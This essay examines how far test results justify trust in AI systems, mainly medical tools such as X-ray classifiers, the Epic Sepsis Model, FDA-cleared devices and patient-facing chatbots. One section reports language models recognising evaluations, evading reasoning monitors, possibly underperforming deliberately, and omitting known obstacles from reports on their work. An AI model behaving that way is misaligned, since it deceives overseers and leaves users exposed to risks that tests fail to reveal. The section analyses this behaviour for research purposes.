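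In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) gives further reasons to doubt test results from deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses large neural networks. Real-world data often contain many kinds of rare event, so even a large test set misses most of them. Developers can also train many models that score equally well on a test but behave differently in use, and because the models are opaque, it is hard to tell which ones to discard. Duede concludes that past accuracy alone cannot justify believing that such a model is reliable. This seems right for a contract that allows one failure in 100,000, but too strong for one that tolerates one in 100 on cases much like those in the test. Duede also accepts that opacity is harmless where people can check the outputs independently, which they can often do when a model only speeds up a task they already understand,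 such as identifying galaxies.

### Memory, updates and requirements that nobody can compute

The X-ray tool fits the description of a function well. It takes a scan and returns a verdict, and one patient's scan has no effect on the next patient's verdict. Many newer systems, however, keep notes between sessions, search the web or run other programs. Shen's definition can cover them if the input includes everything the system has stored and everything it receives from outside, but the number of possible inputs then becomes enormous. If a clinician could reply in any of 20 ways at each of ten turns, there would be about ten trillion possible conversations. The cases also stop being independent, since a mistake the system saves in a patient's notes can affect every later answer about her. Shen grants that a system with inputs beyond the tester's control is no longer deterministic in practice.

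An update creates a new function, so strictly speaking, every certificate based on running the old version applies to a different system. A hospital that needed 300,000 cases to test the old version will need that many again unless it has reason to think the update didn't change the relevant behaviour, and that reason would have to come from knowing what the developer changed.

Shen's tasks also have to be computable from the system's behaviour, but some requirements can't be checked that way. No calculation on the X-ray tool's outputs will show whether its developer obtained the training scans lawfully. Shen admits that moral requirements are hard to express as computations, but thinks people should try harder to do so instead of falling back on interpretability. That is good advice for fairness, where writing down a standard exposes the choice between missed cancers and needless biopsies.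 It works less well for requirements about what a system may base its decisions on. A hospital that forbids a tool to use patients' race can change the race recorded in each file and see whether the output changes. But the tool may infer race from other entries, and someone has to investigate what it relies on to rule that out.

Most patients and many clinicians will never have level 2 access. Shen suggests that developers prepare certificates for them, much as lawyers present evidence to a jury that knows little law. Unlike a jury, however, a hospital that reads only the developer's certificates hears only one side. The theory leaves the question of whether anyone must answer for a misleading certificate to the problem of trust between people.

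### Computational reliabilism

If a system cannot be tested directly on enough cases, other evidence is needed. Supporters of computational reliabilism, a version of the reliabilism described earlier, have tried to identify what that evidence could be. Like Shen, they think people can have good reason to believe an output without understanding how the system produced it.

Durán and Formanek (2018) developed the theory for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. They begin with the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, which says that a process is opaque to a person if she does not know every element of it that bears on whether its result is justified. A large simulation takes far more steps than anyone could check. If people had to check every step, hardly anyone would be justified in believing the results of a simulation, yet scientists use such results all the time.

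Durán and Formanek argue instead that a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. They name four sources of evidence for reliability. First, researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. Second, they can compare models built in different ways, as one group did with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. If both models predict the same thing, the prediction is less likely to be a quirk of either. Third, they can consider how well similar methods have worked in the past. Fourth, they can draw on expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak on its own.

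Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medicine. They argue that reliability can justify a physician in believing an output but not, by itself, in acting on it, because a correct diagnosis does not settle what is best for the patient. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the case compelling but still see reasons for fear. They first discuss the gap between believing an output and acting on it.

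In a later version, *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) sorts the evidence into three groups of "reliability indicators". The first covers technical performance, including accuracy and data handling, the second covers how well the system embodies the relevant science, and the third covers what happens when other people examine, debate and try to replicate the results. For example, a system made by the company BenevolentAI proposed an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a treatment for COVID-19. The system could display a graph of the proteins the drug acts on, and someone who thinks justification requires transparency would point to that graph. Durán and Pozzi emphasise that other researchers later warned that the drug was associated with more herpes infections in some patients, and that the team agreed to be cautious about recommending it for them.

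Durán's main example of why accuracy is not enough is a face classifier from 2016. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photos, some 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them. The network separated the two groups with a score of 0.954, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that overfitting did not explain the first result. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal because of their face. What counts as crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the classifier was largely disconnected from what scientists know about crime.

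A defender of Shen could reply that Wu and Zhang ran a bad test, because their labels recorded who was convicted or wanted and they never tried the network on the contract that would matter to a court. That is fair, but seeing that the test is bad requires knowing something about crime, and nobody could learn that just by running the network.

### Objections to computational reliabilism

Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. Taken literally, this definition is far too generous, because a program that called every scan normal would be right 90% of the time if nine scans in ten were normal. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, instead ask whether outputs are adequate for the task, which includes an acceptable balance between kinds of error. They apply the theory to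 a clinician and a system working together, and add indicators for errors in subgroups of patients, for monitoring after deployment, and for telling users when an update changes the system. These indicators address several of the problems that Shen's framework has with updates and averages.

It also produces a long list of indicators, and nobody has said how to weigh them. Durán acknowledges that they may conflict and leaves their order and weight open. In practice, people will have only a few indicators, which may have too much influence on the verdict. Durán and Pozzi call this the "tyranny of the few". Two hospitals could consider the same system's impressive accuracy and lack of independent replication and reach opposite conclusions, and the theory would provide no way to tell which was mistaken.

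Humphreys raises a different objection, that some errors are so bad that a single one should end our confidence in a system, even if it barely changes the error rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) takes this seriously and discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked. On the new rocket, the software tried to store the horizontal velocity in a number format too small to hold it. Durán replies to Humphreys that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. Formal verification, a mathematical check of the code, would have caught the Ariane 5 error.

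That is plausible, but checking code mathematically is a way of inspecting how a system works. The theory was supposed to make inspection unnecessary, yet it relies on inspection in the case where a good record was most misleading. Engineers can rarely do anything equivalent for a large neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers rather than on instructions someone wrote.

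Durán and Jongsma's argument against explanations also raises a problem for their own position, reliabilism. Suppose that one program classifies skin cancers and a second produces heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced the first. The second may be just as opaque and may leave out whatever matters most, so we would need a third program to explain it before we could trust it, and so on. Reliabilists face a similar regress. If we trust a simulation because of a verification method, we need a reason to trust the method, and Durán and Formanek say they cannot answer where this chain ends. If reliabilists may end the chain at a method with a good record, so may people who use explanations. They could, for instance, deliberately train a model to use a known shortcut and check whether the heat maps reveal it.

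### What explanations add

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes a "justification problem" in which clinicians who cannot understand the reasoning behind a system's recommendation are not justified in accepting it. The electrocardiogram machine seems to be a counterexample to this as a general rule. The paper also notes that information about a system's reliability can help clinicians justify accepting or overriding its outputs in some situations. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that explanations can supply evidence that tests would miss or find only later.

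Shortcuts are the best example of how understanding a system can add to testing it. Shen describes an image classifier that recognised chocolate sauce partly by detecting spoons. Knowing this, people can predict that it will fail on sauce without a spoon and identify sauce where there is only a spoon. An ordinary test would reveal these errors only if it included enough such pictures.

An explanation of how a system works can greatly reduce the number of cases needed to test it. Suppose a heat map suggests that the X-ray tool responds to a metal marker that appears on 1% of scans. To show that the tool misses fewer than one in 100 abnormal scans with the marker, a hospital must test it on 300 such scans without a failure. Finding that many at random would take about 30,000 abnormal scans, but a hospital that knows to look for the marker can select the 300 directly. It still has to run the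 test after seeing the heat map.

An explanation can also help with a single case, where an average is of little use. Most of the X-ray tool's flags in the radiologist's hospital are false alarms. If she can see that one flag is based on a shadow in the lung and another on the metal marker, she has a reason to treat them differently. This works only if the heat maps are accurate, and a hospital can test whether they separate correct flags from false alarms.

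Shen accepts much of this and adds that explanations help when a contract is vague. Someone may see how a model works, conclude that it is unfair, and only later identify the definition of fairness it violates. Shen would still prefer people to settle the contract first and then build a model to meet it. That is sensible when people know what they want, but they often discover what they object to by seeing it.

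Explanations are much better at giving reasons for distrust than for trust. An explanation showing that a model relies on spoons is enough to reject it for some uses, but a model that appears to rely on the relevant part of the lung may still get the answer wrong. Explanations can also misrepresent how a model works, and one that matched a black-box model perfectly would be the same black box. They can also lead people to trust a model more than they should.

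The two sides are closer than they seem, because testing how a system behaves can help explain its outputs. LIME, a widely used method, explains one output by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour on similar inputs. If a system diagnoses flu, LIME might show that sneezing and headache counted for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it. LIME only has to run the black box to do this. In Shen's terms, it uses level 2 access to approximate an answer to a level 3 question.

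### Does medicine need to know why?

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that demands for explanation in medicine may be misplaced. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026) summarises his argument that doctors often succeed by using associations that studies have confirmed, even without a good causal account of why they hold. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for some 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. London concludes that accuracy should come first, and that insisting on explanations could make systems worse or delay ones that would help patients.

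London's comparison with drugs is a good argument against requiring an explanation in every case, but a weaker one for accepting the kind of test that most AI systems have had. A drug trial usually measures what happens to patients, while the Finnish test measured how often the tool flagged abnormal scans. A drug's molecule also stays the same after the trial, whereas a developer can change a model at any time. The comparison therefore supports trusting an opaque system that has passed something like a drug trial and has not changed since.

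Christian Herzog, and later Florian Boge and Axel Mosig, replied that London underestimates what explanations are for. According to Mattioli and Pelillo, Herzog thinks that trust also requires justification, transparency and accountability, and Boge and Mosig want explanations to contain causal hypotheses that people can test. Their point is strongest when doctors want to intervene. A model may accurately predict who will have a heart attack by using features that are associated with heart attacks but don't cause them, and changing those features would not prevent one.

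Much of this dispute assumes that people must give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. Shen says that transparent models have not matched the best black boxes on many important tasks, while Mattioli and Pelillo cite work in which interpretable or causal models did reach the best available accuracy. When an interpretable model is as accurate as a black box, there is little reason to choose the black box. Hatherley et al. (2025) suggest in *Data over dialogue* that an interpretable model could do more for patients' health than even a more accurate black box. Only a study of patients' outcomes, rather than of the models' accuracy, could settle that.

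How much understanding a hospital needs therefore depends heavily on the failure rate that its contract allows. If one error in 100 is tolerable and the hospital has a few thousand suitable cases, a test of behaviour can be enough, and an explanation is a useful extra. If the contract allows only one in 100,000, most hospitals will never have enough cases to test for it, and must rely partly on knowledge of how the system works or how its developers built it. For a large neural network, perhaps nobody knows enough. If so, neither testing nor understanding justifies trusting the system with that contract.

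### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Scientists often also want to use a model to learn about whatever it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it do not provide this, even together. Scientists check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves the causes or mechanisms behind the events.

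A model could predict storms perfectly from barometer readings, and an explanation could correctly report that the model uses the barometer, even though barometers do not cause storms. Improving the model or the explanation would not reveal what does cause them, because both are already as good as they can be. Oh and Jin apply the same reasoning to researchers who trace the circuits inside a neural network, who learn more about the network but not whether the world works in the same way.

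An explanation can still suggest a hypothesis, but according to Oh and Jin, scientists need something from outside the model to show that the hypothesis is worth taking seriously, such as an established theory, evidence from a system they already understand, or an experiment. This is a problem for anyone who hopes explanation software will supply the causal accounts that Boge and Mosig ask for. Scientists can still use a heat map to catch a model that relies on metal markers, since that is a claim about the model. The problem also doesn't affect a radiologist who only wants to know whether a tumour is there, and Oh and Jin agree that reliability can be enough for prediction.

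## Does a test result still hold where the system is used?

The rule of three covers tests without a single failure, but random sampling also tells testers how accurate a measured error rate is. If a system's true error rate is *p* and a tester draws *n* cases at random from those the system will meet in use, then in about 95 of every 100 such tests the error rate she measures will be within

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

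of *p*. With 1,000 cases and an error rate of 10%, that is about two percentage points either way.

This guarantee covers only the population that the cases came from. Testers can't sample next year's patients, so they use past ones, often from a few hospitals that had data to share. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) point out in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that a test set predicts performance elsewhere only if it resembles the data the system will receive there. Machine-learning researchers call a mismatch between the two distribution shift.

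### When the disease is rarer

The simplest shift is a change in the share of patients who are ill. Suppose a tool flags 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones, and two clinics each use it on 1,000 people.

| | 30% of patients are ill | 2% of patients are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 270 of 300 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 70 of 700 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 79% | 16% |
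| Share of clearances that are wrong | 4.5% | 0.2% |

A doctor who learned to trust the tool's flags at the first clinic would be wrong to trust them at the second. This kind of shift is fairly harmless if people know about it, because a clinic that knows its own disease rate can calculate the new figures.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, but they often change. A specialist hospital sees many patients with advanced disease, which is easier to detect than the early disease found in a screening clinic. Images also vary from one scanner to another. If one hospital takes every patient's temperature hourly and another takes it only when a nurse is worried, a missing reading suggests different things at each. Recalculating from the old test result can't correct for changes like these, so the second clinic would need to test the system on its own cases.

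### A network that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They then tested them on X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana. This was external validation, which means testing a system on data from places or times not used to build it. The study used 158,323 images in total.

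They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Training X-rays | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
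| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

As one might expect, the networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other. Surprisingly, the network trained on both hospitals' X-rays scored 0.931 on the pooled images, far higher than on either hospital's images alone.

This happened because 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with only 1% of the NIH ones. In the pooled set, about nine in ten X-rays with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of those without it came from NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked X-rays purely by hospital would score 0.861. A neural network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify an X-ray's source was right more than 99.9% of the time for both NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left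 and right, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital, so hiding the token would not have removed the shortcut.

To check whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana. The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so it is unclear whether the shortcut made the network any worse there. But the shortcut certainly made the network look much better on new images from the original two hospitals, and an Indiana hospital relying on that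 result alone would have been badly misled.

A test result can also mislead when a hospital builds and tests a system entirely on its own patients. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time. The two departments had bought portable scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could use the department where an X-ray was taken to help predict the disease.

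Some shortcuts would pass even external validation. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of patients with the condition show a tube. A network that had learned to detect tubes could do well at every hospital that treats the condition this way. But it would fail on newly arrived patients, who have no tube yet and still need a diagnosis.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

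Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. It kills many hospital patients and is hard to recognise early, when treatment helps most. Epic Systems, whose medical-records software is used by more than half of US hospitals, built the Epic Sepsis Model to predict it, using data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes from their medical record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic told customers that its AUC was 0.76 to 0.83.

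Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, it missed 1,709 of the septic patients (67%) and still raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Patients with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, compared with 7% overall, and clinicians would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case. If clinicians re-examined patients at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 examinations to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

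Even a correct alert is of little use if the doctor already knows the patient has sepsis. The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospital stays in which it raised an alert.

Epic's figures and Michigan's differ partly because they measure different things. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. The fall to 0.63 therefore reflects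 both a new hospital and a new definition, and the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. It also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than 67% of the septic patients. Changing the threshold would not affect the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic's better argument was a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Deaths are the right outcome to measure, but the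 association does not show that the model caused the reduction.

In a second Michigan study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), researchers took the scores that the model had already given 77,000 adults and changed only which scores they counted. With scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a septic patient above a non-septic one 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the model was probably detecting their suspicion, much as a network might detect chest tubes. All three figures come from one model at one hospital. Someone who wanted an early warning could have been shown the 87% figure, which was correct but included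 scores from after doctors had ordered cultures.

Results elsewhere varied just as much. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues found a sensitivity of 14.7% within a six-hour window at two county emergency departments. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), published AUCs for the original model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

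Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the model performed about as well as its developer had reported. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

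Nonetheless, a hospital could not copy another's settings. Catching 60% of septic patients required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, but only 20% of its alerts were right, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUC was lower but sepsis was more than three times as common.

The 60% figure from Wong, Currey and colleagues also excludes patients who became septic in the first hour, when the new version gives unreliable scores if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there, although a prediction would have come too late for anyone already septic on arrival.

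In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### The evidence behind cleared devices

A hospital without the means to run such a study can't assume that a regulator has seen one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets most medical AI onto the market through a route called 510(k), which requires a developer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A product can meet this requirement without evidence that it works on a given hospital's patients or that using it benefits anyone.

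Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked up every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%) to a registered clinical trial. Twelve had posted results, and in three the main measure was something patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

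These counts are probably too low. The researchers found trials mainly through registry links in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed a trial that a hospital ran after clearance. Some devices may also not need a trial. For example, a program that measures the width of the heart on a scan could reasonably be judged on whether it measures correctly.

But the accuracy studies are limited too. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined the public summaries for 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Only 47% gave a sample size, and the median among those was 300 patients. By the rule of three, even a device that made no errors on 300 patients has a result compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 100. The number or location of test sites appeared in 18% of summaries and the patients' demographic characteristics in 4.5%, so for most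 devices a hospital can't judge from the summary whether the test patients resembled its own. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2026) found that 8.6% of the devices in that field reported a formal clinical trial, 68.6% reported an analysis of past cases, and 22.8% reported no clinical testing.

Without public evidence, clearance alone gives a radiologist little reason to believe that a device will meet its trust contract in her department. The missing evidence does not prove that the device is bad, and the FDA also receives reports of problems that it does not publish.

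### Performance drift

Even an evaluation on a hospital's own patients goes out of date. A system's performance can change after deployment even if nobody alters the software, which is called drift. The hospital may start to serve an older population, a new infection may arrive, or doctors may change when they order a test. Mount Sinai's emergency scanners stored their images with light and dark reversed, and switching to such scanners could suddenly disrupt an X-ray tool's performance.

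A system can also change the data that people use to judge it. Suppose a sepsis tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent 20 of the cases. The hospital's records now show 20 correct alerts and 80 false alarms, so the tool appears to have been right 20% of the time instead of 40%. If the developer retrained it on those records, it would underestimate such patients' risk and might stop flagging people who benefit from early treatment.

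The error can also make a system look better than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, which may turn a doubtful case into a recorded one and make the alert look correct. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They were somewhat reassured because sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived, and because it replaced an older alert rather than introducing the first one. Running both models for a while without showing clinicians the alerts would have been the cleanest check, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and could not turn them off.

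Drift makes it harder for a clinician to judge whether to trust a tool, because a fall or rise in its measured accuracy may reflect a change in the tool's performance or in her colleagues' behaviour.

### Language models that recognise tests

Recent large language models may respond differently when they are being tested, unlike an X-ray tool, which gives the same verdict on a scan whether the scan comes from a researcher or a patient. The models sometimes write, in the reasoning they produce before an answer, that they are probably in a test. OpenAI uses the term "alignment evaluation awareness" for when a model behaves more as its developers intend because it detects that they are testing its behaviour. OpenAI places this in a broader category, "metagaming", which also includes reasoning about what a monitor might catch.

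Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks could distinguish X-rays from different hospitals, and training rewarded them for using that difference in their predictions. If a language model can distinguish test prompts from real requests, training may likewise tie its behaviour to that difference. A larger test sample will not show how the model behaves on real requests, because every prompt in it is still a test.

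Suppose, for example, that a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations that it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the rate in real use. If the next version recognises 99% of tests but is otherwise the same, the measured rate will fall to 0.02%. The model will seem ten times safer, although it will give users dangerous advice just as often as before.

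Nobody knows how often models recognise that they are being tested, but signs of this are becoming more common in at least one series of models. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report published on 17 November, covers the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in this model than in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and that the newer model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. His conclusion follows only if the extra awareness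 improved the scores, and more frequent signs of awareness don't establish that it did.

The awareness is difficult to measure. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had another language model read the written reasoning and look for metagaming. The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that this misses any awareness the model does not write down. It notes that Astra solves more problems than an earlier model while writing out far less reasoning, so Astra may be doing more of its reasoning unwritten. This evidence is only suggestive, but it does mean that a future drop in the count could show either that the awareness has declined or that models have stopped writing it down.

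The problem affects some test results much more than others. Recognising a medical exam does not enable a model to make a diagnosis it otherwise couldn't, so a high accuracy score is still evidence of ability, provided the questions were not in its training data. A low score is weaker evidence of inability, because a model might deliberately do badly. Results about conduct, such as whether a model admits that it is unsure or reports a step it skipped, are the most affected. A failure on these tests is still informative. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, even in tests, where one would expect its best behaviour. A pass is weaker evidence, and in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

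METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary testing before release cannot rule this out, and that ruling it out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. A hospital that pays to use a language model does not have such access.

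## Do people make better decisions with a system that tests well?

A test result describes the system working alone, even if the result holds wherever the system is used. In practice, somebody usually has to tell the system what is wrong, read its answer and decide what to do, and they can make mistakes at each step. A randomised trial can measure the combined effect of the system and the person using it. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the system, so that the groups otherwise differ only by luck, and compare how well each group does.

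### Patients who ask a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined they were the patient. They chose one of five options, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The three doctors had agreed on the right option for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

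Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used the models, which implies that the control group named one in a little under half of cases.

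The models were much worse at choosing the right kind of care, which they did 56.3% of the time on their own. Their users chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. A health service that offered patients one of these chatbots because of the 94.9% would have given them no better help than they already had.

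The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so answers that named more conditions were more likely to be counted correct. Participants who used a model named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked directly may well have named more. But the scoring gives no obvious advantage to people with a search engine, who still did better than people with a chatbot.

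### Where the information was lost

The researchers searched each conversation to see whether the model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
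| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the fall occurred because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario came from bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as inconsistency, but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would have asked about.

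An even larger part of the fall occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants then put in their answers, 38.7% were relevant, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than chance. Some relied on how the model came across, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

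These figures allow a rough estimate of how much it would help if the model asked better questions. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but appeared in at most 34.5% of final answers, so participants included it in their answers about half the time at best. If better questions led the model to mention a relevant condition in every conversation, and people still included it only half the time, they would name one in about 50% of cases, roughly the same as the control group did without a chatbot.

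### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues tested whether an ordinary benchmark would have predicted these results, using 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark. But their scores on questions about a scenario's conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did with them on that scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

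An exam question doesn't include either step where information was lost. Its writer has already chosen the relevant facts and put them into medical language, and nobody has to act on the answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's own account and a usable clinical description the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

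Many developers use simulated patients to make tests more realistic, so Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both far more often than real people did. Their scores only weakly predicted people's choice of care, and did not predict whether people would name a relevant condition. The simulated patients were also too uniform, because for 26 of the 30 pairings of a model with a scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did, whereas real people gave mixed answers.

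The participants in the main trial were also role-playing, and were paid £2.25 to read about symptoms they did not have. Someone in real pain might describe it better, or might panic. The scenarios covered common conditions, which people may already know something about, so a chatbot might be more useful for rare ones.

### Has the gap narrowed?

All three models are now badly out of date. Newer ones have more medical knowledge, but a model that already names a relevant condition 95% of the time would gain little from more. Such a model could still help people more by asking better questions, explaining its answers more clearly or giving better advice about where to go for care.

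There is good evidence that chatbots diagnose more accurately when they ask questions. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to one of five chatbots, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model. One let users lead the conversation, and the other four asked for more information before giving a diagnosis. The researchers counted a chatbot as correct if one of its top five diagnoses matched what a health professional had told the user. The four that asked for more information were on average 27.6% more accurate. Chatbots that followed a doctor's standard questions did about as well as those that chose their own.

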